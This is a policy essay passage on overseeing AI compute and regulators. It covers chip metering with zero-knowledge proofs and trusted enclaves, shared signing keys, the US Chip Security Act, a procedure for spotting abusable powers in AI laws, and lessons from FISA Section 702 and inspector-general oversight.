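Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, used this kind of argument against shutdown functions in August 2025, when he wrote that kill switches and backdoors in chips would be a gift to hackers. Nvidia has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because it sells more chips if customers trust them, but the Greek intruders did what he describes. The comparison with the Greek case is weaker for location checks and meters, because a meter handles only totals, not the content of calls as a telephone exchange does.

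### Checking a claim while revealing little

A regulator often needs to answer only a narrow question, such as whether a training run used more than a certain amount of computing. The developer has the evidence but doesn't want to hand over its data and code, and a cautious public shouldn't want the government to have them either. There are two main ways to answer the question without handing them over.

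The first uses a protected area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment. The owner of the computer can put data in but can't read or alter the work inside. The chip signs the result together with a fingerprint of the program that produced it. A regulator and a developer could agree on a short public program that adds up some meter readings and outputs "yes" or "no". The regulator then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and believe that nobody has broken into the chip.

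The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which relies on mathematics instead of that trust. In the usual illustration, a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. His friend claims that they differ. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times running would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can therefore be confident that the balls differ, though he still doesn't know which one is red.

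### Proving that a run stayed under a limit

Take a law with a limit of 10^26 operations and a developer that trains a model on 20,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, the most they could do in 8.64 million seconds is:

20,000 × 10^15 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.73 × 10^26

That is over the limit, so the number of chips and the dates don't settle the matter. (With 10,000 chips they would, because even at full speed the total would be about 8.6 × 10^25, and nobody would need a meter.) In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of full speed, the developer's total is about 6.9 × 10^25, safely under the limit. It can prove this as follows:

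1. Before the run, the developer registers the 20,000 chips. Each has its own signing key and a counter that can't run backwards.
2. At the end, each chip puts its count x into a sealed mathematical envelope, C = g^x · h^r. Here g and h are fixed public values, and r is a random number that hides x. The chip signs the envelope and gives the developer x and r.
3. The regulator checks the 20,000 signatures and multiplies the envelopes together. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the product is an envelope containing the sum of all the counts. The regulator still can't open it.
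4. The developer publishes a zero-knowledge proof that 10^26 minus the sum is not negative. With current methods such a proof takes up less than a kilobyte.

The regulator learns only that the total is under the limit, not the total itself, the count on any chip, the training data or the code. The developer can't open an envelope to show a smaller number, because no ordinary computer can find a second pair of x and r that fits the same C.

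The mathematics is reliable, but a dishonest developer could get around it by using extra chips that it hadn't registered, starting from a model that had already taken 9 × 10^25 operations to train, or presenting the meter readings from a small run as those of a large one. The chips should therefore sign fingerprints of the model at the start and end of the run, so that the regulator can connect each total to a particular model and add the totals of successive runs. Finding unregistered chips still requires sales records and physical inspections, and none of these measures shows whether the model is dangerous.

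### Present costs and weaknesses

The proof in the example takes little computation because it covers only a sum. Proving in zero knowledge that a developer ran a particular program correctly takes vastly more. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which normally takes a fraction of a second. Training a frontier model requires an enormous number of passes through a much larger model, so a complete zero-knowledge proof of training is far from feasible.

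Protected areas are faster, but most are on general-purpose processors, while AI models run on graphics chips, which were on average 12 times as fast in tests cited by Gomes. Nvidia has extended protection to its recent graphics chips, which helps, but the connection between the two kinds of chip has been a weak point.

Tampering is a harder problem, because the person with the strongest reason to cheat owns the chip and can take it apart. In 2025 academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. An attacker with those keys could forge proofs about what a machine was running. O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to tampering, possibly by states, among the problems that still need research. For now, a signed proof is good evidence when it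 comes from a company that is regularly inspected and has a reputation to lose, but it is weak evidence when it comes from a hostile army.

Older chips without the new functions will also remain in use for years. Gomes thinks this is tolerable, as it was when governments phased out leaded petrol, because the share of uncontrolled chips would fall over time. But a group planning something illegal would presumably seek out the old chips.

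### Sharing control among several parties

If a chip needs signed permission to run, somebody must hold the signing key. Cryptography can divide the key so that no single holder can use it. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a secret straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each party receives one point on the line. Two points determine a line, so any two parties can find the key, but one alone learns nothing about it. With a curve in place of the line, the rule can require three parties out of five, or any other number. Newer methods let the holders sign jointly without ever putting the key together in one place.

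Sastry and colleagues compare this kind of control with the locks on nuclear weapons, which take more than one authorised person to open. Gomes describes a design called FlexHEG, in which a tamper-proof processor enforces rules set by anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Those sharing control of a national system could include a regulator, a court, the chip designer and an independent body chosen by the opposition.

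Requiring more signatures on a licence doesn't always protect people better, because it lets fewer holders block the licence. If a licence needs four signatures out of five, any two holders can shut a customer out by refusing to sign. If it needs only two, four holders must refuse, but two careless holders could license a terrorist group. In general, when a licence needs k signatures out of n, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to block it. Alternatively, chips could work by default and stop only when four holders sign an order, but a customer could avoid that order by disconnecting the chips. A legislature worried about oppression should accept the risk of careless licensing for ordinary customers and keep stricter rules for the very largest groups of chips.

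Shared control also fails if one party can bypass it, as a chip designer could by changing the rules with a software update. Updates to the rules therefore need the same signatures. Five key holders in one capital may also all give in to the same president, so at least some should be in other countries. This is easier to arrange for controls that several governments have agreed on than for American export rules.

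### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring location checks or their equivalent on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed in early December to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By 9 December the Act was in the House's final version of the defence bill, which was expected to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The same package would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for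 at least 18 months.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which the sponsor of the Chip Security Act offered for the defence bill in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism can be an inspection, a statement by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, a location check through a trusted server, or something else that Commerce finds convincing, and it doesn't have to be in the chip. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost the government $12 million by 2031, mostly for ten extra staff.

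The industry has disagreed about whether location checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him they could do it. This became more plausible on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which already monitors more than 100,000 chips. It gave no start date. The software estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

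Some supporters want a stronger law. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that "periodic" inspections give smugglers time to move things and that inspectors should arrive unannounced. Rehman, who has no legal training, also notes that the 2025 version allowed 180 days and the later one allows a year. Unannounced inspections are a good idea and reveal nothing more about honest customers. Rehman also wants the law to make Commerce record the location and user of every exported chip, which is riskier. The records would help investigators and perhaps a future treaty, but the June text sets no date for deleting them and no specific limits on their use.

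That text expressly does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or a geofence (a function that disables a chip outside an approved area), or to apply the requirements to chips inside the United States. It does not forbid either step, though, and the next lines preserve Commerce's other powers under export law. Commerce may also impose different mechanisms on different customers, and can give foreign policy as its reason. The bill carries over a part of the 2018 export law that exempts such decisions from most ordinary court review, so a customer singled out for harsher treatment would have trouble challenging it.

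Congress could close most of these gaps with a few lines of legislation. It could bar Commerce from requiring a shutdown function or applying the rules within the United States, and it could require the same mechanism for customers who present the same risk. It could also limit the chip register to enforcing export controls and require Commerce to delete each entry once the chip is out of use.

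## Checking a regime for possible abuse

The gaps in the Chip Security Act are easy to miss because each clause sounds reasonable when its sponsor explains its purpose. A reader is more likely to find such gaps by ignoring the purpose and asking what an enemy could do with the wording. Legislators can check a draft this way, and an opposition party or a newspaper can check an existing regime.

### The hostile-successor procedure

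The procedure has five steps:

1. List every power the regime creates, including what its equipment and records make possible.
2. Assume that a government hostile to its critics inherits all of it, along with the staff and the budget.
3. For each power, write down the worst thing that government could lawfully do with it.
4. Find out who could stop that use, and how many days it would take.
5. Narrow the power, then start again with the new text.

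Moscow's metro shows why the list has to cover equipment. The city introduced Sfera, a system that lets passengers pay by showing their faces to a camera. Sania and colleagues cite reports that by 2022 the authorities had used it to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. A 2022 Russian law exempts the police and security services from its limits on biometric data. Listing Sfera's function as recognising faces at stations, rather than collecting fares, would have made the danger obvious.

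The procedure focuses on lawful uses because courts can't stop them. The list should also include unlawful acts for which no court will give a remedy.

In the fourth step, confirming that someone has the job of reviewer is not enough. The Israeli army said that analysts checked every target its Lavender system recommended, but according to investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues, the analysts spent about 20 seconds on each. It therefore helps to ask how many cases a reviewer has to handle, and whether the official under review can dismiss the reviewer.

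Suppose a draft bill gives an AI agency these four powers:

| Power in the draft | Worst lawful use | Who could stop it, and when | Narrower version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test any frontier model before release | Keep testing a critic's model until after an election | A court, after some months | Testing ends after 30 days unless a judge extends it |
| Demand any document "relevant to safety" | Collect employees' messages about the president | A court, if the company dares to sue | Test records and the safety framework only |
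| Exempt a developer for reasons of national security | Excuse a friend's company from every test | Nobody, because exemptions are secret | Exemptions last 30 days, and the legislature's auditors see each one |
| Require reports of "serious incidents" | Treat a leak about a minister as an incident and demand the user's name | A court, after the agency has the name | A closed list of incidents, with no user names |

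The second round begins with the right-hand column. A hostile agency could announce on day 29 that an update had turned the critic's model into a new one, and start another 30 days of testing. The drafter could then cap the total delay for any developer at 45 days a year. The agency could still waste 45 days, which would be a nuisance, but it could no longer keep a model off the market for a whole campaign.

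Penalties belong on the list as well. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes fines that are tied to a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. This is a sensible way to deter a very rich company, but a hostile agency could collect five late reports and call them repeated violations. Only breaches that a court has found serious should count towards the higher fines.

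A drafter can stop narrowing a regime's powers when the worst remaining use would become public within days and a judge could quickly reverse it, or when further narrowing would let dangerous models through. Too many rounds of checking also do harm, because in each one the drafter is tempted to add another form or hearing. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes an American air-pollution standard for which changing one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. Deleting a power, where possible, is better than surrounding it with procedures.

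### A rough numerical comparison

The procedure finds ways a regime could go wrong, but it can't show whether the regime is worth having anyway. A designer can compare two products to judge that.

The benefit of testing is c × r, where c is the chance of an AI catastrophe without testing and r is the fraction of that chance that testing removes. The harm is a × m × w, where a is the chance that an abusive government gains control, m is how much the testing regime raises the chance of lasting repression under such a government, and w is how bad lasting repression is relative to the catastrophe.

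All the numbers that follow are invented. Let c = 2%, r = 25%, a = 20%, m = 10% and w = 0.1:

- Benefit: 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points.
- Harm: 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 0.2 points.

The regime is worth having on these numbers. Suppose the legislature then adds content tests, which give an abusive government many more ways to misuse the regime and raise m to 40%. The harm becomes 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.008, or 0.8 points, and the regime does net damage. The break-even value of m is 25%. The content tests add 0.6 points of harm, so they would have to raise r from 25% to 55% to offset it. Tests that don't measure whether a model can hack a network or help make a pathogen are unlikely to do that.

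The same arithmetic can help in deciding how to narrow a power. If a 30-day limit on testing cut m from 10% to 6% but also cut r from 25% to 24%, it would remove 0.08 points of harm and 0.02 points of benefit.

The answer depends heavily on w. Someone who thinks lasting repression is half as bad as the catastrophe, rather than a tenth as bad, would set w at 0.5. The harm would then be 1 point, twice the benefit, even without content tests. Disagreement about w is mostly moral, so better data would not settle it.

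The formula also omits several things, most importantly the abuse that oversight prevents. Suppose there is a 10% chance that company insiders use AI to seize power, and audits would reduce that chance by a fifth. With w still at 0.1, the benefit of the audits is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 0.2 points, which cancels all the harm in the first calculation.

Another difficulty is that m measures only what the regime adds. A president who can already remove a model through export rules gains little from a testing law, and m could be negative if the law restricted those existing powers. But a regime that helped a ruling party win elections unfairly would increase a, which the formula treats as fixed. The formula also leaves out every abuse short of lasting repression, such as denying a newspaper the best models for a year.

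 The comparison is still useful because it makes two people who disagree about a bill say which number they disagree about.

### Four regimes compared

The table scores four regimes on protection against abuse, from 0 (little) to 2 (strong). The court-order statute is a law like Anthropic's October draft, which requires a judge's agreement before the government can block a model. The audits are those in the FRONTIER Act, which check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. The scores are judgments, and some could reasonably be a point higher or lower.

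| | China's rules | US arrangement of 2026 | Court-order statute | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 0: covers political content, plus anything other laws ban | 1: aimed mainly at hacking, with no clear public threshold | 2: imminent catastrophe only | 2: the developer's own commitments |
| Decision-maker | 0: a regulator under party control | 0: officials who answer to the president | 2: a judge | 1: a private auditor, but the developer chooses it |
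| Secrecy | 1: published standards, secret official questions | 0: classified benchmark, unpublished framework | 1: a court record, though a judge may seal evidence | 1: published reports with redactions |
| Appeal | 0: in practice, a company that fails retrains its model and tries again | 1: independent courts, but too slow to help in June | 2: a higher court | 1: an audit blocks nothing, but a wrong finding can still hurt a company |
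| Expiry | 0: "interim" rules in force since 2023 | 0: lasts until a president revokes it | 1: a judge can limit each order, but the law stays | 1: Connecticut's related pilot ends in 2030, but a national law might not |
| Data use | 0: companies must report users who break the rules | 1: "appropriate" limits that nobody outside can read | 1: a judge controls the evidence, but not the testers' files | 0: at least five years' storage and no deletion date |

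China's regime is less secret than the American one, because a Chinese company can at least read the list of 31 risks, while an American developer outside the government's programme can't read the framework.

Adding up each regime's scores would be misleading, because a hostile official will use the weakest part and ignore the rest. The weakest part of independent audits is the stored files, a weakness that a deletion date and a warrant requirement would largely fix. The decision-maker score could also fall if officials ran the audit scheme. The Institute for Law & AI describes a proposed federal provision that would let CAISI set up and run a system of private auditors, which would give the Commerce Secretary some influence over who audits whom.

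The court-order statute has no zeros, partly because it gives the government so little power to abuse. But its scores hold only if officials use the statute. The Center for American Progress wants its safeguards, such as court review, to apply to any restriction on a model "regardless of the authority used". Without such a clause, a president could ignore the statute and send another export letter.

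### Warning signs in a working regime

Outsiders can watch for several signs that an oversight regime is being abused. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so the table includes a way to check for abuse.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| One developer waits much longer than others, with no reason given | Its model did something alarming | Compare waiting times for all developers, and have a judge or auditor read the reason |
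| Rivals with similar models get different treatment | One has better safeguards | Show both sets of results to an outside expert |
| A definition widens without a vote | A new danger has appeared | Compare current guidance with the original text |
| Reasons in official logs become vague | Staff are in a hurry | Pick entries at random and ask for the facts behind them |
| Oversight posts stay empty or reports come late | The budget is tight | Compare vacancies with those in the rest of the agency |
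| Suspensions cluster before elections | So do product launches | Compare the dates with the launch calendar |

American police officers who search Flock Safety's network of licence-plate cameras have to record a purpose, but Sania and colleagues cite investigations that found the entries were often too vague for an audit to be useful. Each log entry should therefore have to include a case number and a specific fact.

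An agency can broaden a legal definition in practice without anyone amending it. EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements* (2022) describes a dispute between the FBI and Justice Department lawyers over when agents could search intelligence databases. The FBI read the standard much more broadly than the lawyers did, which a senior department official blamed on "a fundamental misunderstanding". Their poor communication also delayed reports of violations to the court. An agency overseeing AI could similarly broaden a phrase like "materially changed model", so an outsider needs to read its decisions as well as the statute.

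Raw numbers help because officials choose how to describe them. FBI searches for Americans' data in one foreign-intelligence collection rose from 5,518 in 2024 to 7,413 in 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) put the percentage in its headline. The intelligence agencies' own report said the figure had "slightly increased", according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

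### What an expiry date did for a surveillance law

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act offers the best American evidence on expiry dates for surveillance powers. Congress passed it in 2008 to let intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI can search those messages for an American's name without a warrant. AI monitoring carries the same risk of being used beyond its original purpose.

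Congress gave the law an expiry date, so supporters have had to keep winning votes to renew it. The 2024 renewal added substantial limits. An FBI supervisor or lawyer must approve a search for an American beforehand, political appointees may not take part in approving certain sensitive searches, and the Justice Department must audit every search for an American within 180 days. With limited exceptions, agents may not run a search solely to find evidence of a crime.

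The renewal law also ordered a review of the results. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) found that the FBI had adopted all the new rules and that improper searches had fallen substantially. Most of the remaining violations were slips such as typing errors.

The expiry date explains only part of the improvement. Searches for Americans had already dropped from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023, before the renewal. Associated Press' *Report finds big drop in FBI’s use of intelligence database* reports a further drop to 5,518 in 2024. Several of the new rules put existing FBI policy into law, and the FBI had adopted much of that policy after criticism from the surveillance court and Justice Department lawyers. The inspector general could examine only one year under the new rules and declined to conclude that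 the improvement would last. Some officials also worried that agents were now avoiding searches they should make.

Reform was also slow. Justice Department reviewers noticed a sharp rise in improper searches around 2016. In 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's practice violated the statute and the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches, yet significant violations continued in 2020 and 2021. Congress had renewed the law in 2012 and January 2018. An expiry date forces legislators to vote, but they can fix only the problems that someone has found and reported to them.

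In 2026 Congress failed to agree on another renewal, and the law lapsed on 12 June. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that surveillance continued because existing orders stay in force until their own expiry dates. The surveillance court had approved another year in March, so the Brennan Center, which campaigns for civil liberties, calculates that collection can go on until March 2027. Yahoo tested a similar clause in 2008, when it refused to obey an order after an earlier surveillance law had lapsed, and the court made it comply.

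If an AI law had the same kind of clause, a year-long suspension of a model could remain in force after the law expired. The statute should end such orders within, say, 60 days of its expiry, unless a judge finds an immediate danger. It should, however, copy the part of the surveillance clause that kept the court's supervision in force for as long as the surveillance lasted. Limits on how officials use stored data should likewise remain in force after the power to collect it expires.

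The lapse also showed how a government might replace an expired power. Six days before it, the chairmen of two Senate committees asked the administration to draft an executive order authorising surveillance "if necessary" to fill the gap. A testing law should therefore forbid the executive to recreate an expired power under another authority.

By November the argument was about how to bring Section 702 back. The heads of the intelligence agencies urged Congress to act quickly, and some members wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil-society groups objected that attaching it would avoid a proper debate. Congress had not decided as of 18 November. Attaching a renewal to a must-pass bill removes much of the value of an expiry date, because members can't vote against the surveillance without also voting against soldiers' pay.

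Legislators are also reluctant to give up a power that the government depends on. Michigan Public (2026) reports that, according to the government, over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. Hospitals and power companies could come to depend on an AI agency's warnings in the same way. Giving each power its own expiry date would help, since a legislature could then end the agency's access to user records or its power to suspend models without losing the hacking tests.

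### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspectors general audit American government departments from the inside and report to both Congress and the department. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, oversight brought the FBI's improper searches to light. The office has an interest in that conclusion, but the history supports it. Justice Department lawyers and the surveillance court, however, detected most of the improper searches. The office's required reviews of Section 702 appeared 13 years apart, in 2012 and 2025. An AI law should require a review at least every two years and give the inspector access to the secret test results.

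But a president can remove inspectors, as President Trump did in January 2025 when he fired 17 of them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* describes a two-sentence email that dismissed them, citing "changing priorities". The law required 30 days' notice to Congress and specific reasons for each dismissal. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) reports that Judge Ana Reyes thought the violation obvious but did not reinstate the inspectors, because Trump could have given the notice and fired them again a month later. The case was still open in July 2026.

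An independent commission in the United States would now have much the same weakness. The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president, as Caputo explains. American legislators therefore need some overseers outside the executive, such as judges and Congress's own auditors. Countries with different constitutions may still be able to protect a commission's members.

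Weakening an internal audit office attracts less attention than firing its head. The FBI set up such an office in 2020, and it consistently had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 its staff learned that it would become part of another division and lose its senior post. Audits also depend on the information auditors receive. GAO (2026), Congress's audit office, found that the FBI relied on staff to report their own breaches of the rules for assessments, an early stage of investigation. The FBI acknowledged that self-reporting probably undercounted the breaches. An AI agency's computers should automatically log every test, file request and transfer, and immediately send a copy to the overseer.

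Whistleblowers can reveal things that aren't logged, such as a spoken instruction to fail a particular company. According to Anthropic's endorsement of the bill, California's SB 53 protects people who report violations of the law or specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk. A political demand from an official may be neither, so a testing statute should explicitly cover reports of such demands and protect government testers as well as company employees.

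Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel that has to resolve employees' complaints, not just record them, with a representative who speaks for employees so they can stay anonymous. She proposed it for a government project to build advanced AI, but it would suit a testing agency equally well. Her suggested legal standard is a reasonable belief that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. For a testing agency, the standard would also need to cover abuse of the agency's powers.

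These protections do little if the government can dismiss the employee anyway. Wagner (2026), in *Judge*, reports that an October ruling rejected the Trump administration's argument that the main civil-service law takes power that belongs to the president. But in February 2026 the administration had created a category of career officials it can dismiss at will. A testing law should keep its testers out of that category, because a scientist who can be dismissed at will is unlikely to report that a minister told her to change a score.
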